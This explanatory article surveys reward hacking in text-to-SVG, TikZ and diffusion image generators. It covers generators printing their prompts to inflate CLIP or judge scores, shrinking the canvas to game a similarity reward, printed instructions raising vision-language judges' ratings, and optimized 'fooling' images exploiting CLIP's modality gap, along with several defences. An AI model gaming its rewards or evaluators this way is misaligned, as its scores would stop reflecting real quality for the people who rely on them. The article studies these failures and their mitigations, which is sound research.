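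Many reinforcement learning setups penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Rodriguez and colleagues turned this penalty off because it had slowed improvement in their image-to-SVG experiments. This left the model freer to adopt any strategy that raised the reward.

In text-to-SVG generation, the model learned to use the SVG text element to print the exact prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that this artificially raises similarity scores, especially with CLIP-based rewards. They call the behaviour common but don't say how many runs or programs it affected.

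They also don't say which reward they were using when it appeared. They list two text-to-SVG rewards in their description of the method: CLIP's cosine similarity and a judge, a vision-language model that answers questions about the drawing. In an appendix, they report that CLIP-based rewards "were not effective" because SVG drawings look so unlike the natural images CLIP learned from. According to the results section, the models shown there were rewarded only by the judge, Qwen2.5VL-7B, which gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the drawing matched the description. But when they discuss reward hacking, they mention a 72-billion-parameter evaluator as part of the final reward.

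Most likely, the exploit appeared in earlier runs with a CLIP-based reward and the finished models came from later runs with a judge. We can therefore learn little about training on CLIP from the finished models' published scores. For the model trained on icon captions, the CLIP score on icon prompts (multiplied by 100) barely changed, from 30.09 to 30.28, while the accuracy rating from a larger judge rose from 3.77 to 4.13 out of 5.

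To stop the exploit, Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements from each program before rendering it. A program that only prints its prompt then produces a blank picture. They combined this filter with the judge, so the paper doesn't show how well either would work alone. A judge that can read might also reward a printed caption.

In the same project's image-copying experiments, the model learned a similar shortcut, declaring a canvas only one unit wide and one unit high. The software shrank the original image to match before comparing the two, which removed nearly all the detail and made the reward artificially high. In both cases, changing a small piece of code raised the reward more than improving the drawing did.

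### What happens when text commands earn nothing

Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule, giving zero reward to any program with at least one of SVG's three text tags (text, tspan and textPath), even if the rest of the drawing was good.

On their rescaled reward, a valid drawing usually earns just above 0.6, so zero is a heavy penalty. Suppose a model writes four programs for one caption. Three make drawings with cosines of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, and the fourth prints the caption and gets 0.34 (invented numbers). Standardizing the rewards within the group gives these results:

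| Program | Reward without the ban | Standardized | Reward with the ban | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing 1 | 0.61 | −0.99 | 0.61 | +0.54 |
| Drawing 2 | 0.62 | −0.55 | 0.62 | +0.58 |
| Drawing 3 | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.63 | +0.61 |
| Printed caption | 0.67 | +1.65 | 0 | −1.73 |

Without the ban, training moves the model towards printing captions and away from all three drawings. The ban reverses this. It also makes the differences between the drawings almost disappear from the training signal, so at first the model mainly learns to stop using text tags. After that, the differences between drawings determine the signal again. The ban only works if some programs contain no text. If all four printed the caption, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

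Chen and colleagues also removed drawings centred on text from their training data. From their collection of single objects, they excluded prompts containing any of 25 words, including "sign", "logo" and "letter". These choices make it harder to score well by writing words, but the tests show little about how models handle prompts that legitimately ask for text. The 80 objects in their test of composition include a stop sign, and a model that obeys the ban has to build the word "STOP" out of shapes.

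The ban can't rule out writing completely, because it applies only to the code. The model can still use paths, lines and polygons, and CLIPDraw formed letters using only curves. Chen and colleagues tracked which types of element the model used during training, but such a count doesn't show whether a path is shaped like an "S". Running OCR on the finished pictures would detect drawn letters.

However, drawing letters is much harder for this model than printing them. One of the test captions, "A person on surfboard riding on a small wave", has 36 letters. At two or three strokes per letter, drawing it would take around a hundred well-placed strokes, while printing it takes one text element. CLIPDraw uses a gradient to adjust every curve, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce programs that the model happens to write. The model could still gain something from drawing one short word,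 such as "wave", so the ban probably makes writing much rarer but not impossible. The model also improved on composition tests scored by a separate judge, which suggests that it learned to draw and not just to write words.

More recent SVG work has moved away from CLIP-based rewards. In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe CLIPScore as easy to game in reinforcement learning, citing the RLRF experiments. Their reward comes from a judge that rates each drawing on six criteria written for its prompt. To choose between types of score, they measured each one's rank correlation with human quality ratings of 900 SVG drawings, which was 0.55 for CLIP and 0.79 for a judge with a list of criteria. The drawings came from general-purpose language models, not models trained on either score, so the comparison doesn't measure how easily each score can be exploited.

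### How much do copied words add to a score?

Copied text can also distort comparisons between models that weren't trained on CLIP. *TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in models that draw scientific figures in TikZ, a graphics language popular with researchers. Such figures normally contain labels, so text alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

They enciphered all visible text with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so "axis" becomes "nkvf". The figure keeps its shapes and about the same amount of lettering, but its words no longer match the caption. They then recomputed CLIPScore with a SigLIP encoder. The smaller the share of the original score that remains, the more that score depended on matching words.

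The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on a test set of about 1,000 captions. The second column shows whether the part of the model that writes the code receives the caption as text. In the basic TikZero models, an added network converts the caption into the kind of embeddings that an image would produce, and the code-writing part receives only those.

| Model | Receives caption as text | CLIPScore | CLIPScore after ROT13 | Share kept |
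|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | Yes | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | Yes | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (built on a language model) | Yes | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned with captions as text | Yes | 15.7 | 8.7 | 55.6% |
| Idefics 3 (8B) | Yes | 14.3 | 4.9 | 33.9% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned | No | 10.7 | 6.5 | 60.9% |
| TikZero (squared-error training) | No | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
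| TikZero (cosine training) | No | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| AutomaTikZ (13B) | Yes | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75.0% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (built on a vision-language model) | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 36.6% |

Human-made figures kept 50.8% of their score, so about half of a good figure's score can depend on its text. Keeping a low share of the score therefore does not by itself indicate cheating.

The cipher shrinks some models' leads considerably. The language-model version of AutomaTikZ v2 leads the cosine-trained TikZero by 5.7 points before enciphering and 0.8 afterwards. Belouadi and colleagues conclude that AutomaTikZ v2's advantage came mainly from reproducing strings, not from better visuals. GPT-4o's lead over TikZero+ falls from 7.6 points to 1.8.

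They suggest that GPT-4o may copy captions too much, since its share is below that of the human-made figures. Copied text may have inflated GPT-4o's score, but human raters also ranked it first when they judged how well figures from four of the models matched the captions. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o got 0.40, TikZero+ got 0.03, AutomaTikZ v2 got −0.18 and the cosine-trained TikZero got −0.25.

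The fine-tuning of the two TikZero versions differed only in whether the code-writing part also received the caption as text. The version that received it had a CLIPScore 5.0 points higher before enciphering and 2.2 points higher after it. More than half of the improvement depended on legible words, but the remainder suggests that the figures also matched their captions better in other ways.

The cipher may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because replacing useful labels with gibberish could lower the score more than removing them would. Belouadi and colleagues did not train their models to raise CLIPScore, so these results show how much copying occurs, and how much it raises the score, before any optimization for CLIPScore.

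### Cheap letters and difficult scenes

These systems differ greatly in how easily they can produce text. A model that writes SVG needs only one command, and the words to print are already in its input. VQGAN+CLIP and CLIPDraw have to assemble every letter, but CLIP's gradient guides them, and their prompts were short. A language model barred from using text tags has neither the command nor the gradient. Generators should therefore write out their prompts most often in the first case and least often in the last. The available reports fit this pattern, although none of these experiments compared all three cases.

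The harder a scene is to draw, the less reward the generator loses by writing instead. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a bare word had a higher average CLIP score than the drawings in the SVG experiment by Chen and colleagues, even after training. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the SVG experiment used full captions as prompts and a different mix of CLIP models for scoring. But they suggest that a model with access to the text command could score higher by printing its prompt at the start of training than by drawing at the end. Simple vector shapes also look unlike most of CLIP's training images, which lowers the reward for drawing, while printed letters stay sharp and legible.

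A better generator should less often print its prompt on an empty canvas instead of drawing the scene. But adding words to a good picture can still raise its CLIP score, since legible text raises the scores of ordinary photos too.

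## Do today's diffusion models write prompt words that nobody asked for?

Today's diffusion models occasionally do this, and tuning them on rewards can make it much more common. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OCR software on pictures whose prompts gave no reason to show text. The open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repeated words from the prompt in 0.4% of these pictures. A version tuned on several rewards, including the CLIP-based PickScore, did so in 4.4%. But another of those rewards was for rendering text, so PickScore may not be the cause.

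### How Wang and colleagues counted the writing

SD3.5-Medium and the study's other generator, FLUX.1-dev, are diffusion models from 2024. A diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of steps, usually forty in this study. Diffusion models have no text command like the one that let the SVG model print its whole prompt, but recent ones can draw legible words.

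The tuned versions, DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD, come from earlier work by other groups. Those groups first trained specialists, each on a single reward: PickScore, GenEval (which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects), or an OCR reward for spelling requested text correctly. They then trained a single student model to imitate the specialists on the student's own partly finished pictures.

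Wang and colleagues had each model generate three pictures for each of the 2,048 prompts in the PickScore benchmark. They sorted the prompts by wording alone. For 1,633 prompts, a faithful picture would contain no text, which gives 4,899 pictures per model. Another 128 prompts name an object that normally carries text, 193 describe a scene where text is typical, and 94 specify the words to show.

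A picture counts as repeating the prompt if the OCR software finds two neighbouring content words or any six consecutive characters from the prompt. For the prompt "The devil using a heat press", "heat press" would count, but "devil" alone is too short at five letters. The rule misses badly misspelled words, so it probably undercounts attempts to write the prompt.

However, some prompts in the no-text group read like headlines. One begins "You can save up to 24 hours a week", and a poster with those words would be a reasonable response. This prompt was still included after stricter filtering left 789 prompts. Some of the writing is therefore unrequested only in the sense that the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for it.

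### How often the models repeated their prompts

The table gives the results for the 4,899 pictures where no text was expected. PickScore is divided by 26, the scaling that Wang and colleagues use.

| Model | Pictures with any text | Pictures repeating prompt words | PickScore ÷ 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium, original | 166 (3.4%) | 21 (0.4%) | 0.838 |
| SD3.5-Medium, DiffusionOPD | 699 (14.3%) | 218 (4.4%) | 0.912 |
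| SD3.5-Medium, Flow-OPD | 238 (4.9%) | 66 (1.3%) | 0.872 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 177 (3.6%) | 8 (0.2%) | 0.844 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionOPD | 266 (5.4%) | 44 (0.9%) | 0.907 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-OPD | 276 (5.6%) | 54 (1.1%) | 0.904 |

Tuning also improved the models' spelling, which could inflate the increase. The original model may have attempted just as much writing, but the software couldn't read it. On a separate test with requested text, SD3.5-Medium's OCR accuracy rose from 0.529 before tuning to 0.930 in the DiffusionOPD version.

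For the 94 prompts that specify words, the software found text in 83% of the original model's pictures and 88% of the DiffusionOPD version's. Since it can usually detect the original model's lettering, better spelling can't explain why pictures with any text became four times as common when no text was expected. Better spelling may explain part of the tenfold rise in repeated prompt words.

The increase was much smaller for FLUX.1-dev. Its DiffusionOPD version has almost the same PickScore and OCR accuracy as the SD3.5-Medium version, but repeated prompt words a fifth as often. The amount of writing therefore depends heavily on the original generator as well as the rewards.

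Tuning had a larger effect when the prompt named an object that normally carries text, such as a book or a T-shirt. For these prompts, the share of SD3.5-Medium's pictures that repeated prompt words rose from 14% to 46% with DiffusionOPD. Words are less surprising on these objects than across a landscape, but the prompts didn't say which words to use.

### Slogans and plain descriptions

Wang and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts that sound like slogans or titles and 100 descriptions of scenes with nothing to write on. They generated four pictures per prompt with each of six models that make a picture in four steps. For the slogan and title prompts, the four-step version of the original SD3.5-Medium wrote words from the prompt in 16.8% of its pictures, compared with 78.2% for the four-step DiffusionOPD model. None of the six models did this for the scene descriptions.

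Finding none in 400 pictures doesn't rule out a true rate of just under 1%. The forty-step DiffusionOPD model also repeated words from some ordinary benchmark descriptions, such as "Pulsing aqua energy in a capsule". But the contrast is far too large to be chance, and it shows that these models don't put captions on everything.

Two explanations fit this contrast. A slogan resembles the quoted strings in requests for text, so a model trained on such requests could treat it as words to print. A slogan is also hard to picture, so a CLIP-based reward would be higher for images that spell it out, as with the nonsense prompts that Materzyńska and colleagues gave to VQGAN+CLIP.

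### Which reward caused the writing?

The OCR reward is an obvious possible cause of unrequested words. It increased the SD3.5-Medium specialist's OCR accuracy from 0.529 to 0.924, and rewarding a model for matching requested words doesn't discourage it from writing words elsewhere. The PickScore specialist's accuracy also rose, to 0.629, without any reward for text. This could mean that PickScore favours legible words, but the GenEval specialist's accuracy rose too, to 0.597, so part of the gain may be a general effect of tuning.

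The cleanest comparison would apply the same OCR rule to each specialist. Wang and colleagues show pictures for fourteen prompts from four specialists, each trained on a single reward. They present the pictures as showing which reward the writing is associated with, but their discussion never names that reward. They chose these prompts because the DiffusionOPD model had repeated a word from each, so the examples can't show how often the specialists usually repeat prompt words.

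They also plot how often each prompt's words recur against its average PickScore, but they report no correlation. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because some prompts get higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to writing. A better test would compare pictures for the same prompt with and without the words.

The averages do rule out writing as the main source of the improvement in PickScore. DiffusionOPD raised SD3.5-Medium's average score from about 21.8 to 23.7 (after multiplying by 26 to undo the scaling), while the share of pictures with repeated prompt words rose by four percentage points. To produce the whole gain, the writing would have had to add about 48 points to each of those extra pictures, more than twice the average total score. It could still have raised the score slightly.

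Written words can also become more common in images without any gain in PickScore. Wang and colleagues tested a version of SD3.5-Medium that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model from examples instead of a reward. Its PickScore stayed at 0.838 on the divided scale, but it repeated prompt words in 40 pictures, compared with 21 for the original. In the slogan test, a four-step model with supervised fine-tuning reached 0.610. Unless the examples came from a model tuned on PickScore, this shows that written words can become more common without a CLIP-based reward.

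Hong, Kao and colleagues also trained a generator on a single CLIP-based preference reward, using HPS to tune the small open model Janus-Pro-1B (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Colours became oversaturated and objects were distorted or duplicated, but they don't list writing among the failures. None of their metrics counts unrequested text, so they could have missed occasional words, and a small generator may struggle to form legible ones.

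### Does adding the prompt to a picture raise its score?

PickScore may well respond to written words. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that it is a fine-tuned version of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, one of the model sizes in which Hufe and colleagues found text-reading attention heads. But fine-tuning on human choices could have weakened the response, since people may dislike stray or garbled lettering.

A direct test would be to write each prompt on its picture and compare the scores before and after. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* with a different kind of scorer, vision-language models that rate how well a picture follows an instruction. They used 500 pictures from DALL-E 3 in five categories, such as animals and indoor scenes. Before generating the pictures, they changed details in many of the instructions so that the pictures would match the original instructions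 to different degrees.

In one condition, they printed the full instruction over the picture. In another, they added only the words "Reference Image", which shows whether any text at all would raise the rating. The table gives the range of changes in average rating across the five categories for five of the eight judges.

| Judge | Full instruction added | "Reference Image" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0% to +7.0% | −1.7% to +6.0% |
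| GPT-4.1-mini | +3.0% to +10.9% | −0.3% to +5.8% |
| GPT-4o | +7.5% to +44.1% | −7.6% to −0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +5.8% to +12.6% | −2.2% to +1.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39.1% to +109.6% | +7.4% to +36.6% |

The full instruction raised the average rating for every judge and category. For GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, the unrelated phrase had little effect or lowered the rating, so the matching words mattered. Either text raised LLaVA's ratings, but the instruction raised them much more. On animal pictures, the instruction raised LLaVA's average rating from 0.83 to 1.74.

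A single keyword from the instruction usually had a smaller effect than the full text. Hwang and colleagues also told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes that didn't affect how well the picture matched the instruction. The warning barely helped, as the full instruction still produced an average increase of 5.3%, compared with 5.8% without the warning.

These judges are often proposed as replacements for CLIP-based rewards, so the result also matters for attempts to fix those rewards. It is weak evidence for the size of the effect on PickScore or HPS, which compare two embeddings and don't generate an answer. Hwang and colleagues also added the text to finished pictures, so they didn't test whether a generator would learn to write it.

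### Unrequested text without a CLIP-based reward

A generator tuned with DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, learned to write words in its pictures for a different reward. Hong and colleagues explain that a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. Wang and colleagues describe one result from 2024, a picture of eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written across it.

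The string looks like a failed attempt at "six turtles". The generator drew the wrong number of animals, but a rough spelling of the right number could still have influenced the description. The reward contained no CLIP score, but some vision-language models, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder, so a reward of this kind can still inherit CLIP's sensitivity to text. This single published picture shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

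Diffusion models can also add text without any reward training. In 2023, TaeHo Yoon and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo of a human. Some pictures had prominent text, and others showed text in place of a person. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, about 23.7% of the samples from this one prompt were judged unacceptable. That rate can't be compared directly with the rates for SD3.5-Medium, which cover many prompts and a newer model, but the pictures show that unwanted text doesn't by itself indicate reward hacking.

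The training data is a likely explanation. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION's web images, many of which have parrot captions, meaning captions that repeat text visible in the image. It could have learned from these that pictures often display words from their captions.

More recent tests also find unwanted text. *MetaLogic* (2025) lists it among the common errors of FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3. In TangPoetryBench, a 2026 test of pictures based on poems, generators are told not to include text. Wang and colleagues report that 119 of its 1,280 pictures (9.3%) still had a text problem, a category that includes words from the prompt and garbled characters.

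In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned a newer generator, FLUX.2-dev, without a dedicated OCR reward. They then examined 205 of the tuned model's pictures that were judged worse than the original model's. Garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring faults, though they don't give a count. In one example, meaningless strings appeared on a napkin.

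The preference reward in that run apparently came from a model built on Qwen3.6-27B, not CLIP, and trained on about five million human votes. But a second reward used a checklist for each prompt, including questions about any text the prompt requested, so training still rewarded some writing.

Some of the unrequested text may also have come from the test procedure. A language model expanded each prompt before the picture was generated, with instructions to supply quoted words for signs, labels and screens. The original FLUX.2-dev received the same expanded prompts, so the expansion wouldn't fully explain a fault that appeared after tuning.

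Ban and colleagues tuned a second generator, Ideogram 4, and found that tuning could badly damage its ability to render text. They added an OCR reward to prevent this and saw no clear signs of reward hacking. An OCR reward therefore doesn't always cause obvious unrequested writing, although they didn't count such writing the way Wang and colleagues did.

### Attempts to reduce the writing

StepX-OPD is also the name of Wang and colleagues' own model. It is a version of SD3.5-Medium that learns from the DiffusionOPD specialists and makes pictures in four steps. It repeated prompt words in 94 of the 4,899 pictures (1.9%), less than half as many as the forty-step DiffusionOPD model. But its share on the slogans was 0.820, slightly above the four-step DiffusionOPD model's 0.782.

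An optional change, which they call the precise teacher, reduced the writing further. At each point in the process, a diffusion model of this type outputs a velocity, the direction and rate at which the noisy picture should change. A four-step student makes large jumps, so the specialist's velocity at one point can be a poor guide to the whole jump. The precise teacher follows the specialist through several short steps to a finished picture and averages the velocities along the way. If z is the noisy picture, τ its noise level and v̄ the average velocity, then

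$$z - \tau\,\bar{v} = \hat{x}_0$$

where x̂₀ is the finished picture. The student thus learns a direction that leads to the same endpoint as the specialist's short steps. Wang and colleagues tried this with three training set-ups, again using the prompts where no text was expected.

| Set-up | Repeated prompt words, before and after | Any text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard StepX-OPD | 94 → 84 | 304 → 298 |
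| Simpler starting model, DiffusionOPD specialists | 101 → 87 | 284 → 292 |
| Simpler starting model, Flow-OPD specialists | 71 → 70 | 190 → 236 |

These reductions are small enough to be chance, and pictures with any text became more common in two of the three set-ups. The slogan test gives stronger evidence, as the share fell from 0.820 to 0.610. OCR accuracy on requested text barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.895, so the model didn't lose its ability to write. But even with the precise teacher, the standard model repeated prompt words four times as often as the original SD3.5-Medium.

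Ban and colleagues instead changed the reward. During training, a vision-language model checked each picture for garbled text. If it found any, they set a positive preference reward to zero and left a negative one unchanged. For example, a standardized reward of +1.2 would become 0, but −0.5 would stay −0.5. Clean text earned no bonus, so the generator couldn't gain reward just by satisfying the check.

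With this veto and a second one against unwanted photorealism, the tuned model beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 63.5% of comparisons, almost the same as the 64.2% without the vetoes. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%. When Ban and colleagues instead added the checks' results as a separate reward, the win rate was only 52.6%.

However, the text check flags only garbled, misspelled or meaningless words and text repeated many times by mistake. A correctly spelled word from the prompt, written once, would pass. A separate checklist covers prominent additions that the user didn't request, but it applies to prompts that call for strict adherence, which made up fewer than a third of the training prompts.

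## How can a meaningless image get a high CLIP score?

CLIP's image encoder responds to faint patterns that people can't see or make sense of. Each pattern changes the score very little, but an optimizer can combine thousands of them in one image. The result can look like static and still score higher than real photographs of the requested object. This method doesn't need legible words, unlike a typographic attack.

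### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. An optimizer can make one for CLIP by following the score's gradient, moving each pixel value in the direction that raises the score.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) explains why such small changes are enough. Suppose the score changes in proportion to each pixel value. If the optimizer changes n values by ε each, always in the favourable direction, the score rises by

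n × ε × (mean absolute gradient)

The gain grows with n even if ε stays too small to see. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255. Assume a mean absolute gradient of 0.0001 (an invented number). Changing every value by one step then raises the score by

150,528 × 1/255 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.059

In the CIFAR100 test of ViT-B/32, correct labels outscored the average image-label pairing by about the same amount, so an invisible change could raise the score about as much as having the right object in the picture. That increase would be about twelve times the correct label's median lead over the best wrong label.

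Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. If every gradient had a size of 0.0001, random steps of 1/255 would typically change the score by 0.00015. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still be easy to fool on purpose.

Real encoders aren't linear, so optimizers need many small steps. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on a task where CLIP picks which of two images is more similar to a third. The ViT-B/32 model matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, but 0.0% of the time after an attack that changed the third image's pixel values by at most 4/255. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack controlled practically every answer.

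### Patterns that predict labels but look like noise

These patterns may carry real information about photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed to the image. Some features are useful but not robust. They help to classify ordinary photos, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Training for accuracy favours any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

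To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that category. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called ships or frogs. Yet a new classifier trained on it correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

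In a harder version, all the images from one category received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible objects would give wrong answers on the test. The new classifier still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photos.

The experiment used classifiers with fixed categories, not CLIP. But CLIP's training also favours any pattern that helps match images to captions, so CLIP probably learns such features too.

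Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues mention some built by Preetum Nakkiran that don't use predictive features. A new classifier can't learn anything from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one model's weights.

Two models trained on similar data can learn the same hidden features, so an image that exploits those features may get a high score from both. Checking a generator with a second scorer is more likely to catch images that exploit a bug in the first model's weights, because the bug is less likely to affect the second model.

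### The modality gap leaves room for higher scores

The modality gap keeps the cosines between even well-matched photographs and their captions near 0.30. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that this gap begins before training. An encoder with random weights places all its outputs in a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones.

Training doesn't bring the cones together. In OpenAI's trained CLIP, Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, where every embedding has length 1. They also nearly removed this gap in new models before training them, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training.

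The gap can persist because CLIP's loss depends only on the differences between cosines. In the three-pair example from the first section, adding 0.3 to all nine cosines would leave the loss at exactly 0.103. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that under certain conditions training leaves a constant offset between images and captions. This offset is at right angles to the differences among the images and among the captions. The cosine then has two parts:

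$$\cos(x, y) = ab + x' \cdot y'$$

Here a and b are the positions of the image and the caption along the direction of the gap, and x′ and y′ are the rest of their embeddings. For ordinary images and captions, ab is the same for every pair. Suppose a is 0.41 and b is −0.41, which gives the measured gap of 0.82. Then ab is −0.17, which lowers every cosine by 0.17.

If an image had an a of −0.41, ab would be +0.17 instead, and the image's cosine with every caption would be 0.34 higher. A score of 0.30 would become 0.64. Photographs don't have such embeddings, but an optimizer that controls every pixel may find an image that does, or one whose a is at least lower than a photograph's.

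This calculation simplifies the geometry, but a single direction does account for most of the gap in several CLIP and SigLIP encoders. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that one direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between these encoders' average image and text embeddings. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the explanations and concludes that the mechanism is still not understood.

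### One image that matches many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, suspected that the gap would allow one unnatural image to beat the real match for many captions at once. They took the titles and artists of ten famous paintings and searched for an image x that maximizes

$$\min_{k}\; \cos(x, c_k)$$

where c₁ to c₁₀ are the captions. Maximizing the lowest cosine prevents the search from doing very well on a few captions and ignoring the rest.

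They tried three searches on a version of ViT-L/14. The first started from random pixels and followed the score's gradient for 1,000 steps. The second started from an existing picture and also followed the gradient, but changed no pixel value by more than 15/255. The third used only the scores to evolve inputs to Stable Diffusion's image decoder, over 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, or roughly 560,000 images.

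| Image | Cosines with the ten captions |
|---|---|
| The correct painting | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| One of the other paintings | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Optimized from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Optimized from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolved without a gradient | 0.32 to 0.38 |

Random noise scores no better than the wrong painting, so a search has to find a meaningless image that scores highly. The evolved image shows that this search can work without a gradient, though it then needs many more attempts and reaches a lower score.

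The image made from an existing picture still looks like it, with some unnatural patterns on top, but the cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings is only 0.29. Smaller limits on the change, of 10/255 or less, worked poorly, so matching ten unrelated captions requires larger changes than those in a typical adversarial example.

Freiberger and colleagues then targeted 25 ImageNet categories with a single image, which they optimized from random pixels. The image scored higher than 99.92% of the real validation photos from those categories when both were scored against the caption for the photo's category. It also beat 87.3% of photos from the 975 categories they had not targeted, probably in large part because many ImageNet categories are closely related.

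Blurring any large patch of the images made for the paintings lowered the scores for those captions by 0.1 to 0.2, so the patterns that raise the score are spread over the whole image. Taking random crops during scoring, as CLIPDraw does, should disrupt these patterns, but an optimizer may still find ones that survive cropping.

### Defences against these images

The first defence moves the image and text embeddings each a quarter of the gap towards the other. For each fooling image, the table gives the share of real photos in the 25 categories that score lower.

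| Search | Original CLIP | Same image after the shift | New image optimized after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| From an existing picture | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolved without a gradient | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The shift makes the old images almost completely ineffective, which supports the link to the modality gap. But the last column is the relevant one for a generator trained on the shifted score, and there one image still scores higher than 39% to 63% of real photos.

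Chowers and colleagues also recommend narrowing the gap and report that this makes CLIP's answers more stable without reducing accuracy. They tested this by adding noise to the embeddings or rewording the captions, which are much weaker tests than optimizing pixels against the score.

The second defence is a separate network that detects fooling images. It was right 99.01% of the time on a test set that was half ordinary photos and half fooling images. All the fooling images came from the same kind of search as the detector's training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against a generator that can learn to avoid detection.

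The third defence retrained CLIP to match noise and fooling images with a special label. The retrained model gave the old fooling images low scores, but another search found a new one that scored about as well as real photos. SigLIP and BLIP were also vulnerable to the attack.

### Recognizable pictures from CLIP alone

Images optimized for a CLIP score don't have to look like static. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels directly, without a generator. This is called inversion because it works backwards from an embedding to an image.

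They discouraged static in three ways. At every step, they applied random shifts, rotations, colour changes and noise to copies of the image and scored those copies. They penalized large differences between neighbouring pixels. They also enlarged the image from 64 to 128 and then 224 pixels a side during the 3,400 steps, so the search had to find the broad layout first.

Images made by inverting CLIP are strange but clearly related to their prompts, such as "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". Images from CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million images looked much worse than those from OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million.

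A recognizable image can still contain things nobody requested. For "A beautiful landscape", an automatic safety checker flagged all three inversions as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The words closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to an inverted image's embedding included obscenities and slurs, even though the optimizer had made the image score well for the prompt.

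Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got clearer pictures by optimizing at many resolutions at once. They write the image as a sum of layers:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each layer P_r is an image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The formula enlarges all the layers to full size and adds them, and the tanh function keeps the result between black and white. At each of 100 steps, the optimizer adjusts every layer to raise the average score of 32 shifted and noisy copies of the picture across three CLIP models.

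The layers probably help because one value in a coarse layer controls a large area, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels in that area. If brightening all the neighbouring pixels would raise the score, their gradients add up and the coarse value changes quickly. If the gradients alternate in sign, as in fine static, they cancel. Fort and Whitaker say they don't yet have a complete theory of why the method works so well.

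Adding the parts one at a time shows the effect. Optimizing the pixels directly gives static. Shifts, noise and several models add some structure, and the layers turn it into a recognizable picture. The examples include volcanoes, winter streets and national flags. They are selected pictures that people did not rate, and the quality varies between prompts and runs.

Even so, the pictures are evidence that CLIP's raw gradients contain more than noise. No part of the system had learned to generate images, so the information about what a volcano looks like must have come from those gradients. In images that look like static, finer patterns obscure this information.

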